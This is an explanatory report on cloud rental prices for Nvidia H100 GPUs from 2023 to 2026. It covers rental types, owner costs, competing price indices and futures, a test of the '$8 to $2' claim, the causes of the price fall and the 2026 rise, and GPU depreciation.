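# The fall in cloud rental prices for Nvidia H100 GPUs, 2023–2025

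## What does it mean to rent an H100 by the hour, and who records the price?

The H100 is a graphics processing unit (GPU) that Nvidia designed for artificial intelligence. A GPU does many simple calculations at once, and training a neural network consists mostly of such calculations. Nvidia announced the H100 in March 2022 and began shipping it in volume that autumn. The large cloud providers made it available to customers during 2023, and from that year on AI companies trained many of their largest models on H100s. Most users rent the chips from a company that keeps them in a data centre, and they pay by the GPU-hour, which is the use of one GPU for one hour.

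An H100 has several rental prices at any moment, and the organisations that record them collect different data. The usual account is that the price fell from about $8 an hour during the 2023 shortage to about $2 in 2025, then rose in 2026, but how well this holds up depends on which price one follows.

### The machine and the ways to rent it

Although the price is per GPU, the standard machine is a server with eight. The eight chips share one board, and Nvidia's own high-speed links let them exchange data much faster than an ordinary network would. One H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, too little to train a large model, so engineers split the work over many GPUs. These have to pool their results at every step, and a slow connection leaves expensive chips idle. A training cluster therefore needs fast networking between servers as well as inside them. Amazon Web Services (AWS) groups its eight-GPU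 servers into clusters of up to 20,000 GPUs, according to IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026). Someone running a small finished model may need only one GPU and no special network, and can look for a cheaper machine.

On-demand rental is the shortest commitment. The customer takes a GPU at the posted price and keeps it until they release it. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that providers change this price only when utilisation, the share of their GPUs that customers have rented, gets very low or very high. Utilisation varies from day to day, while a chart of the price stays flat for a long time and then jumps. Spot rental is cheaper because the provider may take the GPU back at short notice and the customer has to save work often enough to avoid losing much of it. Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, put the typical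 spot discount at 46% in November 2026 for the group of chips that includes the H100.

Customers can also sign contracts that reserve GPUs for a fixed term at a negotiated price. Smaller AI companies mostly sign for one to three years. The leading AI laboratories sign most of the four- and five-year contracts, which can each cover tens of thousands of GPUs and which providers can borrow against. SemiAnalysis reports that most of the rental market is under contracts of six months or longer. Buyers and sellers agree on these prices privately and rarely publish them, which is the main reason rental prices are hard to measure.

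There are also three kinds of seller. The hyperscalers (AWS, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud) rent out GPUs alongside databases, storage and other cloud services. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave and Lambda mainly rent out GPUs. On a marketplace such as Vast.ai, many owners offer machines for short rentals. Hyperscalers tend to post the highest prices, though their large customers often negotiate lower ones.

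H100 rental prices vary widely by seller and contract terms. In October 2026 IntuitionLabs listed AWS's eight-GPU server at $55.04 an hour on demand, or $6.88 per H100. The same server cost $5.97 per GPU-hour through Capacity Blocks, an AWS product in which the customer prepays for a reserved period. Runpod and Lambda both charged $3.99 per GPU-hour. A few months earlier IntuitionLabs had found prices ranging from $1.38 on the cheapest marketplaces to $12.29 at the most expensive hyperscaler. The chips may be functionally identical, as IntuitionLabs said, but the services differ in networking, storage, support and the likelihood of interruption.

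### What an hour costs the owner

Behind all these prices is a cost, and Patel and Nishball (2023), in *GPU Cloud Economics Explained*, worked it out for SemiAnalysis in December 2023. They took a company that buys an eight-GPU H100 server on borrowed money at 13% interest and places it in a rented data centre. The server, with its share of the networking, costs $7,025 a month in capital. Hosting, which includes the power, costs $1,871. A month has about 730 hours, so:

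($7,025 + $1,871) ÷ (8 GPUs × 730 hours) = $8,896 ÷ 5,840 ≈ $1.52 per GPU-hour

Capital makes up 79% of that cost, or about $1.20, and hosting the remaining 32 cents. By contrast, an ordinary server without GPUs costs $301 a month in capital and $220 in hosting. Hyperscalers run their buildings far more efficiently than most rented data centres, which need around 40% extra power for cooling and transmission, and this gives them an advantage on ordinary servers. On a GPU server that advantage nearly disappears because the chips cost so much. Patel and Nishball think this is why so many neoclouds could enter the business, since what they mainly needed was money.

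Patel and Nishball call the $1.52 a simplified figure and warn that several of its assumptions did not match real data centres at the time. It also assumes that somebody rents every GPU for every hour. At 75% utilisation, the same server costs its owner about $2.03 for each hour sold, because most of the cost is capital and leaving the server idle saves very little.

### Who records the price

The main public source for contract prices is a monthly SemiAnalysis survey of more than 100 neoclouds, buyers and sellers. It reports the range from the 25th to the 75th percentile of H100 prices on one-year contracts. SemiAnalysis checks the answers against transaction data and against deals that it arranges itself. For March 2026 the range was $2.00 to $2.70, and the headline figure was the midpoint, $2.35. The survey is the only public measure that focuses on contracts, which account for most of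 the market's volume. However, outsiders cannot see who answered, the range leaves out half of the prices, and SemiAnalysis is not fully independent because it brokers deals. The prices also assume that the customer pays about a quarter up front, which makes contracts look slightly cheaper relative to on-demand rental.

SemiAnalysis publishes a second H100 series that is easy to confuse with the survey. The *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes it as an hourly weighted average of prices from hyperscalers, neoclouds, marketplaces and resellers, with the survey results blended in. Hyperscalers count for more than the others, though the exact weights are not public. If a source stops reporting, the index uses its last price for a limited time, and a cap rejects implausible jumps. The result is smooth and hard to distort, but it is not a price that anyone pays, and it can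 miss a turn in the contract market. Between January and March 2026, the one-year contract range rose from $1.50–2.05 to $2.00–2.70, while the composite slipped from $2.82 to $2.80.

Financial firms wanted a daily price they could trade on. Silicon Data (2025) launched an H100 index on Bloomberg terminals in May 2025, using 3.5 million price points from rental platforms and adjusting for differences between machines. Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)*, a page on a sister index, showed the H100 figure at $3.10 around 21 November 2026. According to ICE (2026), the exchange group that owns the New York Stock Exchange, Silicon Data's rival Ornn counts only completed transactions at spot prices. Completed sales are better evidence than advertised prices, but spot deals are the smaller end of the market, and an index built on them can be volatile. One anonymous guide, *SDH100RT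 SDB200RT Silicon Index*, describes a chart from May 2026 on which Ornn's H100 index rose sharply to about $3.20 and fell back to $2.63, while Silicon Data's rose gradually to $2.64. The guide is plainly biased towards Silicon Data, so this is only weak evidence.

Neither firm discloses its method as fully as CF Benchmarks, whose draft *CF H100 Neo-Cloud GPU Compute Index* (2026) sets out every rule for a newer index. Each hour, the index would take on-demand quotes from 15 named neoclouds and marketplaces, excluding hyperscalers. It would drop a provider whose average price had moved by more than 33% since its last accepted value, or whose average was more than 60% away from the panel's median. All remaining quotes would count equally, except that a provider with more than 25% of them would have its weight cut to 25%.

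The draft applies its 25% cap only once, so a provider can still end up above it. Suppose a marketplace supplies 60 of 100 quotes and a neocloud supplies 20. The cap cuts the marketplace's weight to 25% and spreads the excess over the other 40 quotes, each of which now counts 1.875 times. The neocloud ends up with 37.5% of the index.

Trackers of list prices are simpler. Sarı collects the rates that providers post, takes each provider's median for the month, and then takes the median across providers. For November 2026 this gave $3.92 on demand for the H100, against $3.26 for reserved GPUs in the first week of the month. The method excludes negotiated contracts and gives a tiny provider the same weight as AWS, and the reserved figure mixes commitments of different lengths. Customers also can't always rent at the posted price, and Sarı could confirm availability for only 30% of H100 listings.

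The longest daily history comes from Vast.ai, whose listings the tracking site 500.farm has logged since October 2022. These are asking prices on a single marketplace, and the log has gaps. *Robustness Evaluation of GPU Cloud Pricing Benchmarks under Incomplete Observations* (Wong, 2026) uses the log to test how much missing prices affect a benchmark. Wong sorted the listings for the H100 and four other GPUs into up to six groups, by machine size and whether the machine was in a data centre, and defined each day's benchmark as the median of the group prices. Wong then deleted prices in 5,800 simulated runs over 190 days and compared the resulting benchmark with the one based on the full data.

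The benchmark's accuracy depended heavily on how prices went missing. When whole days were missing, the benchmark appeared on only 77% of days, but it was exact on those days because they had no missing prices. When the cheap groups were missing, it still appeared on 86% of days but was wrong by about 8% on average, with no visible sign of the error. Filling each gap with that group's last price, for up to seven days, cut the error to under 1%. Refusing to publish on doubtful days improved none of ten cases by Wong's main criterion, which trades accuracy against missing days. The sizes of these errors depend on the median rule. With an average weighted by the number of GPUs on offer, one of the errors under random loss fell from 5.3% to 2.1%.

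An 8% error is about 20 cents on an H100-hour. The choice of what to measure can make a much larger difference. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares two measures from October 2026. An index of completed H100 rentals at neoclouds stood at $2.74 an hour on 16 October. The provisional median of advertised on-demand prices for the week of 12 to 18 October was $3.53, or 29% higher, based on 36 listings by 34 providers.

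The difference in how the two measures are constructed would probably produce a gap that wide, but missing data of the kind Wong simulated would not. The transaction index gives more weight to larger rentals, and large customers tend to get better prices, while the advertised median gives a barely used listing the same weight as a busy one. EconoTimes warns against comparing the two directly and names neither index, so readers cannot trace the figures to their sources. Anyone who compared the advertised price on one date with the transaction price on a later date would find a 22% fall even if the market had not moved.

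### Futures on the rental price

Once people sign financial contracts based on an index, the choice of index affects how much money they make or lose. A futures contract fixes a price now for a later date. In 2026 several exchanges announced cash-settled futures on GPU rental. No GPUs change hands, and the losing side pays the difference between the agreed price and an index.

CME Group, the largest of these exchanges, planned to start on 5 October with one contract on Silicon Data's H100 index and another on its index for the B200, a newer Nvidia chip (CME Group, 2026). Each contract covers 730 GPU-hours, a month's rent of one GPU, so a one-cent move in the index is worth $7.30. Monthly contracts are available up to 36 months ahead. A neocloud with one eight-GPU server could sell eight contracts at $3.00 per GPU-hour. If the index settled at $2.60, the neocloud would collect 40 cents × 730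 × 8, or $2,336, to make up for the lower rent it could then charge. This protection works only if the neocloud's own prices move with the index, and they may not if it relies on one-year rental contracts.

ICE announced futures on Ornn's index in May. In September Nodal Exchange followed with a plan for futures on an index from a firm called Compute Desk, according to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026). These futures need approval from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator. In August the CFTC asked for public comment before drafting rules, according to *CFTC Prepares to Draft Rules for Trading Compute Derivatives Contracts* (PYMNTS, 2026). *CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026) reported that CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, objected to the long review because the prediction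 market Kalshi already offered a similar product. FutureSearch's *January 2027* describes a bet of that type, which pays out on the monthly average of Ornn's index for the H200, the H100's close successor.

CME missed its October launch date because it lacked approval, as Campbell had predicted in September in *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*. On 23 October Duffy still hoped for approval "sooner rather than later", as Basar (2026) put it in *CME on Track for Record Year*. Six days later, Srinivasan (2026) reported in *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* that the regulator's request had drawn more than 100 responses and that the exchanges were still preparing to launch.

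## How far did the price fall, and is "$8 to $2" right?

The claim that prices fell from $8 to $2 an hour, or by 75%, goes back to October 2024. In *$2 H100s*, Eugene Cheah advised readers of the newsletter Latent Space to rent H100s rather than buy them, because the market had gone from a shortage at $8 to a glut at $2. Cheah had co-founded Featherless.AI, which runs open AI models for paying customers, so he followed GPU prices closely and stood to gain from low ones. None of SemiAnalysis's published price series shows a fall that large. Its one-year contract price fell by 44% between early 2023 and October 2025, and about half of that fall had been reversed by April 2026.

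### Where the $8 came from

In Cheah's account, H100 rentals started at about $4.70 an hour and then "were going for over $8" as startups rushed to train models that would help them raise their next funding round. By the start of 2024, the price was about $2.85 at several providers. By August 2024, customers willing to bid at auction for short rentals of days to weeks could find H100s for $1 to $2 an hour.

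Cheah names no seller, buyer or dataset for the $8 price. Later articles have repeated it, including LeoDex's *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike, Bloomberg Terminal index shows* (2026). The starting price of $4.70 is easier to support. According to *More Cloud GPUs on the Way*, a DeepLearning.AI news item from late 2023, CoreWeave's H100 prices started at $4.76.

Most other offers from that time were much lower. Voltage Park, a new nonprofit provider, advertised H100s from $1.89 an hour. *H100 GPU Cloud Availability and Pricing*, an undated guide that seems to come from 2023 because it lists no H100s at AWS or Google Cloud, reports that Lambda cut its on-demand price from $2.40 to $1.99. It also lists CoreWeave at $4.25, or $2.23 with a reservation, and FluidStack, a smaller provider, at $1.99. The exception was AWS, which charged about $98 an hour for eight H100s on demand, or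 more than $12 each. Even with a three-year commitment, its cheapest package cost about $43 an hour, or $5.38 per GPU.

Some H100s did cost more than $8 an hour in 2023, but the documented ones were at a hyperscaler's list price, and others were offered for about a quarter of that. The low offers had conditions. Voltage Park was serving only selected startups and planned to admit everyone else in January 2024. It rented out at most eight GPUs by the hour; anyone who needed more had to take a lease, with a limit of 248 GPUs on a short one and 4,088 on a year-long one. Its rivals had more customers than they could serve. A posted price of $1.89 was therefore of little use to a startup that needed several hundred GPUs the following week, and it's quite possible that some of these startups paid $8.

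It's harder to believe that $8 was the going rate. In December 2023 Patel and Nishball put the best deals at around $2 an hour and wrote that they had seen "desperate folks get fleeced for more than $3 an hour". They had looked at funding proposals from more than a dozen GPU clouds, and they would not have considered $3 excessive if $8 had been normal. The $8 figure is probably what some hurried customers paid for short-term access at the worst of the shortage.

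### What the $2 was

The $2 figure was unusual too, at least when Cheah wrote. In the third quarter of 2024, SemiAnalysis put the on-demand price at $3.45 and the one-year contract price at $2.15 to $2.45, both above the auction price of $1 to $2. The sellers at these auctions were often companies that had already paid for a cluster, no longer needed part of it, and preferred some income to none. Short rentals of small clusters suit a developer who is adjusting an existing model, but a company training a large model needs many connected GPUs for months. Cheah expected large clusters to keep renting for $2.90 or more.

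Both prices in "$8 to $2", the comparison Cheah's article made famous, are short-term prices. A small customer with no contract and flexible timing may have seen a drop that steep. For long reservations, the article's figures show a fall of about 29%. Providers were asking $4 or more in 2023 for commitments of three to five years, typically with half to all of the money up front, and $2.85 or more in 2024.

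The $4 figure is well above the $2.65 to $3.30 range that SemiAnalysis recorded for one-year contracts in the second half of 2023. Both can be right, since the SemiAnalysis range leaves out the most expensive 25% of deals and Cheah was writing about founders who paid extra to get to the front of the queue.

Cheah's figures also fall by nearly two thirds around the end of 2023, from over $8 to $2.85, and much of that drop probably comes from a switch between one kind of price and another. His $2.85 for the start of 2024 is almost exactly the midpoint of the SemiAnalysis one-year contract range for that quarter, $2.80. That midpoint had fallen by only 6% since the second half of 2023. The SemiAnalysis composite, which gives more weight to hyperscalers, was still at $5.78.

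### Three SemiAnalysis series

SemiAnalysis reports the composite, the on-demand price and the one-year contract price side by side, so each can be compared with its own earlier values. All figures are in dollars per GPU-hour, and the ranges run from the 25th to the 75th percentile.

| Period | Composite index | On-demand | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half 2023 | – | – | 2.70–3.40 |
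| Second half 2023 | 6.62 | – | 2.65–3.30 |
| First quarter 2024 | 5.78 | – | 2.50–3.10 |
| Second quarter 2024 | 4.77 | 3.90 | 2.20–2.50 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | 3.91 | 2.85–3.15 | 1.90–2.10 |
| Second quarter 2025 | 3.34 | 2.50–3.00 | 1.80–2.10 |
| July 2025 | 2.79 | 2.25–3.00 | 1.70–2.00 |
| October 2025 | 2.84 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.45–1.95 |
| November 2025 | 2.80 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.45–2.00 |
| January 2026 | 2.82 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.50–2.05 |
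| March 2026 | 2.80 | sold out | 2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | – | sold out | 2.10–2.70 |

Taking the midpoint wherever there is a range, the falls from the first figure in each series to late 2025 are:

- Composite, second half of 2023 to November 2025: (6.62 − 2.80) ÷ 6.62 = 58%
- On-demand, second quarter of 2024 to November 2025: (3.90 − 2.60) ÷ 3.90 = 33%
- One-year contract, first half of 2023 to October 2025: (3.05 − 1.70) ÷ 3.05 = 44%

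The contract figure doesn't depend much on the choice of midpoint, because the bottom of the range fell by 46% and the top by 43%. The on-demand figure is less precise, because SemiAnalysis gives a single price for the second quarter of 2024 and a wide range for 2025. The fall is 44% if measured to the bottom of the 2025 range and 23% if measured to the top.

These percentages also cover different periods. The on-demand series starts in the second quarter of 2024, so it misses any change in that price during the shortage and just after it. From that quarter to October 2025, the composite fell by 40%, the on-demand price by 33% and the contract price by 28%. The contract price, which applies to most of the trade, fell least.

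The two price falls differ more in dollars than in percentages. Renting one eight-GPU server for a 730-hour month would cost $46,720 at $8 per GPU-hour and $11,680 at $2, a saving of about $35,000. At the contract midpoints, the monthly cost fell from $17,812 to $9,928, a saving of about $7,900.

More than three quarters of the fall in contract prices had happened by the last quarter of 2024, although people often describe the fall as happening up to 2025. The contract midpoint had dropped from $3.05 to $2.00 by then, and it lost only another 30 cents over the next year. Even when contract prices were falling fastest, between the first quarters of 2024 and 2025, they fell by 30%, less than Cheah's estimate of at least 40% a year, which he thought applied especially to small clusters.

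The $2 figure is roughly right for 2025, since a price of about $2 had become fairly ordinary by the second half of the year. The bottom of the on-demand range reached $2.00 in August and September, and most one-year contracts were at or below that. The $8 starting price is the problem, because one-year customers had never paid anything close to it.

A second index fell in the first half of 2025. AI CERTs reported that Silicon Data's H100 index averaged $2.36 in June, down 23% from $3.06 some months earlier.

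### The AWS cut of June 2025

Hyperscalers cut their list prices later, and AWS did so in a single step. AWS's *Announcing up to 45% price reduction for Amazon EC2 NVIDIA GPU-accelerated instances* (2025) set out a 44% reduction in the on-demand price of its H100 servers from 1 June, from about $12.29 to $6.88 per GPU-hour. Customers who committed to one or three years of spending got reductions of 25% to 45% on H100 servers, depending on the plan. The on-demand price of the newer H200 fell by 25%.

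AWS's price cut alone seems to have moved the SemiAnalysis composite. The composite fell 16%, from an average of $3.34 in the second quarter of 2025 to $2.79 in July, while the midpoints of the on-demand and contract ranges each fell by only about 5%. AWS's exact share of the drop is unknown, but a large cut by a heavily weighted seller is the obvious explanation. The composite then stayed between $2.79 and $2.90 until March 2026, while the contract price fell and then rose by more than a third. Part of the composite's 58% fall is therefore a change in AWS's list price, which large customers may not have been paying.

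Even after the cut, AWS charged more than three times the supposed market price of $2. TrendForce, a market research firm, relayed a *Financial Times* report that AWS, Microsoft, Google and Oracle had kept their rates largely unchanged while smaller providers pushed the average down. AWS's own announcement contradicts that report for the H100, but the report fits Google better. In July 2026 IntuitionLabs found Google Cloud listing an eight-GPU H100 server at $88.49 an hour, or $11.06 per GPU.

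### The rise in 2026

The contract price reached its low in October 2025, with a midpoint of $1.70. It was $1.78 in January 2026, then rose to $2.08 in February, $2.35 in March and $2.40 in April. The April figure is 41% above the low and 21% below the level of early 2023. SemiAnalysis reported that some customers were by then renewing H100 contracts at the same rate they had signed at two or three years before.

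The SemiAnalysis table has no on-demand prices from February because there were no on-demand GPUs left to rent. Customers who already had them were keeping them. When SemiAnalysis looked for as few as 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had sold out completely. As in 2023, posted prices were a poor guide to what a new customer could get.

AWS raised the price of Capacity Blocks, its prepaid reservations, more than once in 2026. From 1 July, an H100-hour cost $5.191 in its US regions and $4.72 elsewhere, according to Miami Herald's *Amazon quietly raises price tag on EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML* (2026). Some AI chip rates rose by about 20% in that round, after another increase earlier in the year. By October the H100 rate had risen another 15%, to $5.970. The on-demand price was still $6.88, as set in 2025, so the discount for prepaid reservations shrank from about 25% to 13% in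 three months.

Neoclouds raised their list prices by more. IntuitionLabs found that Runpod's rose from $3.29 to $3.99 between August and October. Lambda, one of the best-known neoclouds, went from $2.99 in 2025 to $3.99 in late 2026. That is twice the $1.99 in the early guide, from during the shortage, but the two prices may be for different versions of the H100. The 2026 price is for the version in eight-GPU servers, while the guide lists no version.

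The spot market moved up less steadily. Ornn's H100 price set a record of $2.94 on 25 May, according to LeoDex, and soon fell by 3% to 9%. 정 (2026) reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* that it rose 22% in a month, from $2.69 in early August to $3.28 on 7 September. Prices for completed rentals at neoclouds were lower and steadier. EconoTimes reported the transaction index at $2.74 on 16 October, up 4.6% in 30 days. That implies about $2.62 in mid-September, well below Ornn's figure from the week before.

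In November AIMultiple put the median on-demand list price at $3.92 but still found H100s at $1.79 on a platform called Lium. A renter who shopped around could pay less than $2 in late 2026, just as in 2023.

The rise may already have ended. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported that a surplus had built up within a few weeks and that rental rates for Nvidia's chips were falling again.

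## Why did the price fall, and why did it rise again in 2026?

The price fell because H100s came onto the rental market faster than demand for them grew. It rose in 2026 because demand for computing power jumped while new servers were expensive and slow to arrive. Each change had several causes at once, and accounts of them rarely include figures that would separate their effects.

### The 2023 shortage

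TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, could make enough of the H100's silicon in 2023 but could not package it fast enough. The slow step was CoWoS, which mounts the processor and its memory close together on a shared base. *Nvidia H100 GPUs* (Pascal, 2023) attributes this explanation to a retired semiconductor professional. The memory was also scarce, because it is hard to make and most or all of it came from one firm, SK Hynix. An H100 took about six months from the start of production to sale, so Nvidia could not raise output quickly.

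Nvidia raised its prices somewhat, but mostly it rationed chips. Each cloud company had an allocation and could get extra chips by bringing in an end customer that Nvidia liked, such as a well-known AI startup. CoreWeave, in which Nvidia had invested, ended up with more H100s than Google Cloud. Cloud executives suspected that Nvidia held chips back from companies that were designing competing chips, though Pascal labels this speculation.

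Pascal also estimated that the main buyers wanted about 432,000 H100s, including 50,000 for OpenAI, 30,000 for each of four big clouds and 100,000 for the smaller clouds together. The total adds up only if Meta wanted 100,000, a number Pascal had heard privately. Pascal first lists 25,000 for Meta, which would make the total 357,000. At about $35,000 each, 432,000 chips would cost $15 billion, or three and a half times Nvidia's data-centre revenue for February to April 2023. Pascal calls the figures guesses and admits some double counting, since a cloud and the startup renting from it may both want the same GPU.

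Some of this demand came from companies that ordered GPUs before they needed them because they worried that they would not get any later. These early orders made the shortage worse and meant that some buyers would have GPUs to spare once deliveries caught up.

### More GPUs and more companies renting them out

By the year after the shortage, the wait for an H100 had fallen from 8–11 months to 3–4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Buyers of Nvidia's highest-end H100 AI GPU are reportedly reselling them*, which relays reporting by The Information. Some buyers were cutting their orders or reselling chips because unused ones were expensive to keep. Nvidia had not lowered its chip prices, and laboratories that wanted tens of thousands of GPUs in one place still faced delays of several months.

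Complete servers did get cheaper. Pascal's price for an eight-GPU H100 server in August 2023 was $300,000 to $380,000. *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) gives a typical quote of about $270,000 by October 2024. The configurations may differ, but even a drop from the top of Pascal's range would cut the capital cost of a GPU-hour by only about 35 cents, from about $1.20. The one-year contract price fell by about $1.05 over roughly the same period, so most of the fall reduced the owners' profit margins.

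Those margins had attracted a lot of competitors. By December 2023, SemiAnalysis had seen a dozen or more funding proposals. Ten months later, Patel and Nishball were tracking a couple of dozen small neoclouds, most of which had fewer than 10,000 GPUs or had not installed any yet. *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System* (Patel, Chen and Nishball, 2025) reported over 100 providers by March 2025. The first count covers companies looking for money and the last includes the hyperscalers, so the counts can't give a growth rate, but they do show that customers had far more sellers to choose from.

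New cloud companies, or neoclouds, change how owners price their H100s, but not how many Nvidia makes. According to SemiAnalysis, before late 2025 the neoclouds cared most about keeping their GPUs rented, even at low prices, because they expected the next generation of chips to push rents down. Some venture capital firms also bought clusters for the startups they invested in. They rented out 512 or 1,000 GPUs for short periods, well below neocloud prices, in exchange for shares.

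Resale had a similar effect, and accounted for many of the cheap auction offers of August 2024. Many startups that signed long leases in 2023 waited six months or more for their GPUs. Cheah thinks that many had given up on training their own models by the time the hardware arrived, or gave up after training their first few. These startups typically had between 8 and 64 servers to spare, but Cheah gives no figure for the total capacity they resold.

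### Why small developers needed fewer GPUs

The startups gave up on training their own models from scratch because they could get good ones for free. Meta's Llama 3 and similar open models were strong enough that a small company could fine-tune one, or train it a little further on its own data. Fine-tuning usually takes one eight-GPU server and rarely more than four servers, while training even a fairly small model from scratch takes at least 16. Cheah estimated that fewer than 50 teams in the world still needed 16 or more H100 servers to train models, while more than 50 clusters of that size existed. Both numbers are one person's guess, and many of the clusters were already serving other customers.

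Running open models, which is called inference, also created work for GPUs, but it did not require H100s. Nvidia's L40S had a third of the H100's performance at a fifth of the price, so it did more inference per dollar. AMD and Intel sold alternatives that Cheah's company had tested and found to work well on a single server.

Cheah's other explanation is that the largest developers, such as Meta and xAI, were leaving the public clouds to build their own clusters. This is only partly convincing, because the largest buyers were still renting. According to Patel and Nishball, in October 2024 Microsoft was spending about $200 million a month on GPUs from neoclouds, and some neoclouds were planning to install hundreds of thousands of Blackwell chips for OpenAI. But the largest buyers may well have lost interest in older clusters of a few thousand H100s, which would have been enough to lower the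 H100's price.

Demand for H100s appears to have grown while the price fell, though not as fast as supply. If demand had collapsed, the number of H100s in use would have fallen along with the price, but Nvidia was selling more of them and companies were still raising money to buy them.

### Blackwell and the $0.98 forecast

In March 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that once the new Blackwell chips were shipping in volume "you couldn't even give Hoppers away". A pricing model by Patel and colleagues led to a milder version of the same conclusion. The model divides the full hourly cost of owning each type of chip by the work the chip does in an hour, which gives a cost per unit of training, or per million tokens (pieces of text) for inference. It then averages these unit costs across chip types, weighted by how common each type is worldwide. Multiplying that average by the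 work an H100 does in an hour gives the hourly rent an H100 should earn.

Their example uses the GB200, a Blackwell chip that Nvidia sells in racks of 72. They put its unit cost for training at 56% below the H100's. If the two chips cost about the same per hour, the H100 must be doing 44% as much work. Against a GB200 at $2.20, a customer would therefore pay:

0.44 × $2.20 ≈ $0.97 per H100-hour

Patel and colleagues give an H100 price of $0.98, which is 55% below $2.20. They write that the price would have to be "65% lower", but that would make it $0.77, so the 65% is probably a mistake. For inference, they put the GB200's unit cost 75% below the H100's. Taking 75% off $2.20 gives an H100 price of roughly $0.55.

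The example assumes that the GB200 alone sets the market's average cost, which would be true only once most of the world's computing power came from chips like it. Suppose both chips cost $2.20 an hour and the GB200 has a weight of a quarter in the average. The average unit cost is then 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.44 = 86% of the H100's, and the H100 should rent for about $1.89. The model therefore predicts a gradual decline as Blackwell chips arrive. Patel and colleagues reported that the model's forecasts for the H100 had been within 2% to 3% over the previous year.

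But Blackwell can't explain most of the fall in contract prices, because most of it came before the end of 2024, when few customers could rent a Blackwell chip. Until then, Blackwell could affect prices only through expectations. Patel and colleagues say buyers turned their attention to Blackwell late in 2024, but they attribute the earlier decline to rising H100 production.

That is probably the best single explanation, but its effect is hard to isolate. Production, new clouds and resale all increased in 2024, and these increases largely involve the same chips. Nvidia ships them, a neocloud buys them, and a startup leases them and sublets what it doesn't use. Separating the causes would require quarterly figures for H100 shipments, resold capacity and utilisation. Neither SemiAnalysis nor Cheah published those figures with their explanations, and both have commercial interests in the rental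 market.

### What a buyer in 2024 could expect to earn

Cheah calculated that someone who bought an H100 in 2024 to rent out would earn less than in the stock market if the starting rental price was below $2.85 an hour, and would lose money if it was below $1.65. Cheah assumed that each GPU cost $50,000 to install and maintain, before electricity and cooling, and lasted five years. Cheah also assumed that the GPU was always rented and that the rental price gradually fell to half its starting level.

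Over five years, or 43,800 hours, a rental price that falls steadily to half its starting level averages three quarters of that level. A GPU that first rents for $1.65 an hour therefore earns about $54,000, just above its cost. One that starts at $2.85 earns about $94,000, which Cheah equates to a return of barely 10% a year. These figures assume the GPU is rented every hour, which Cheah conceded was unrealistic. If it is rented only 80% of the time, the break-even starting price rises from $1.65 to about $2.06.

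Cheah's assumptions implied poor returns for anyone who bought H100s in 2024. One-year contracts cost about $2.00 per GPU-hour in the last quarter of that year, and he projected that the price would fall to $1.80 a year later and $1.70 by the spring of 2026. Prices at first fell slightly faster than that, with the midpoint reaching $1.70 by October 2025, but by April 2026 it had risen to $2.40.

### Why the price rose in 2026

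Most people in the industry had not expected the rise, according to SemiAnalysis. Demand for H100s held firm in late 2025 even as Blackwell chips arrived, which SemiAnalysis attributes first to open models and growing inference. In early 2026 AI agents added much more demand. An agent works through a task in many steps, often alongside other agents, and uses far more computation than a chatbot answering one question. Annualised revenue at Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $25 billion about a quarter later. Image and video generators were also growing quickly.

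Supply tightened at the same time. Contract prices for two common types of computer memory were on course to reach four to five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised prices by more than the extra cost of the memory, and some cloud companies delayed or cancelled new clusters because they no longer expected a good return. By about March, the wait for new Blackwell clusters stretched to June or July, and customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

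Existing H100s also stopped returning to the market because AI laboratories renewed their expiring leases, in some cases for another four years, which left none of those GPUs for new customers. SemiAnalysis treats the renewals as a cause of the shortage, and they were one in the one-year market. But the laboratories renewed because they needed the computing power, so the renewals were not a separate cause from rising demand. It is also unclear how much of the price rise came from the delayed clusters, because SemiAnalysis does not say how many there were.

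Open models can help explain both the fall and the rise. They ended many small companies' need for a training cluster, then created steady demand for any GPU that could run them. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, from September 2026, compared eleven open models with eight closed ones. For a given level of ability, the cheapest suitable open model completed a task for about a fifth of the closed model's cost. Ornn argues that demand for running open models keeps older GPUs useful. Ornn sells GPU price data, but its explanation fits the timing.

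The pricing model got the ratio between old and new chips about right but underestimated Blackwell's price. On Ornn's figures for 7 September 2026, as 정 reported them, the H100 rented for $3.28 and the B200, a Blackwell chip, for $6.75. The H100 was at 49% of the B200's price, close to the 45% in the GB200 example, although the chips and contracts are not quite the same. But Blackwell rented for around three times the example's $2.20, because companies couldn't get enough of the newest chips and were bidding for the older ones as well.

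### How fast does a GPU lose value?

The rise also complicated a dispute over depreciation, which is how a company spreads the cost of equipment over the years it expects to use it. If a company expects to use a $50,000 GPU for six years, it records a cost of about $8,300 a year. If it expects to use the GPU for only three years, the annual cost doubles and reported profit is lower.

The large technology companies had been lengthening these periods. According to *Depreciation* (2025), a blog post that collects arguments against the longer periods, Microsoft went from four years to six in 2022 and Alphabet did the same in 2023. Amazon went from five to six, then returned to five for some equipment, a change it expected to cut its 2025 operating profit by $700 million. The short-seller Jim Chanos argued that if Meta's AI chips lasted two to three years, most of its profits were "materially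 overstated". *The Economist* estimated that a three-year life would take $780 billion off the combined value of five companies. *Depreciation* also gives the hypothetical example of a lender that seizes a one-year-old GPU carried in its books at 80% of the original price, and suggests that a buyer would value it at perhaps 20%.

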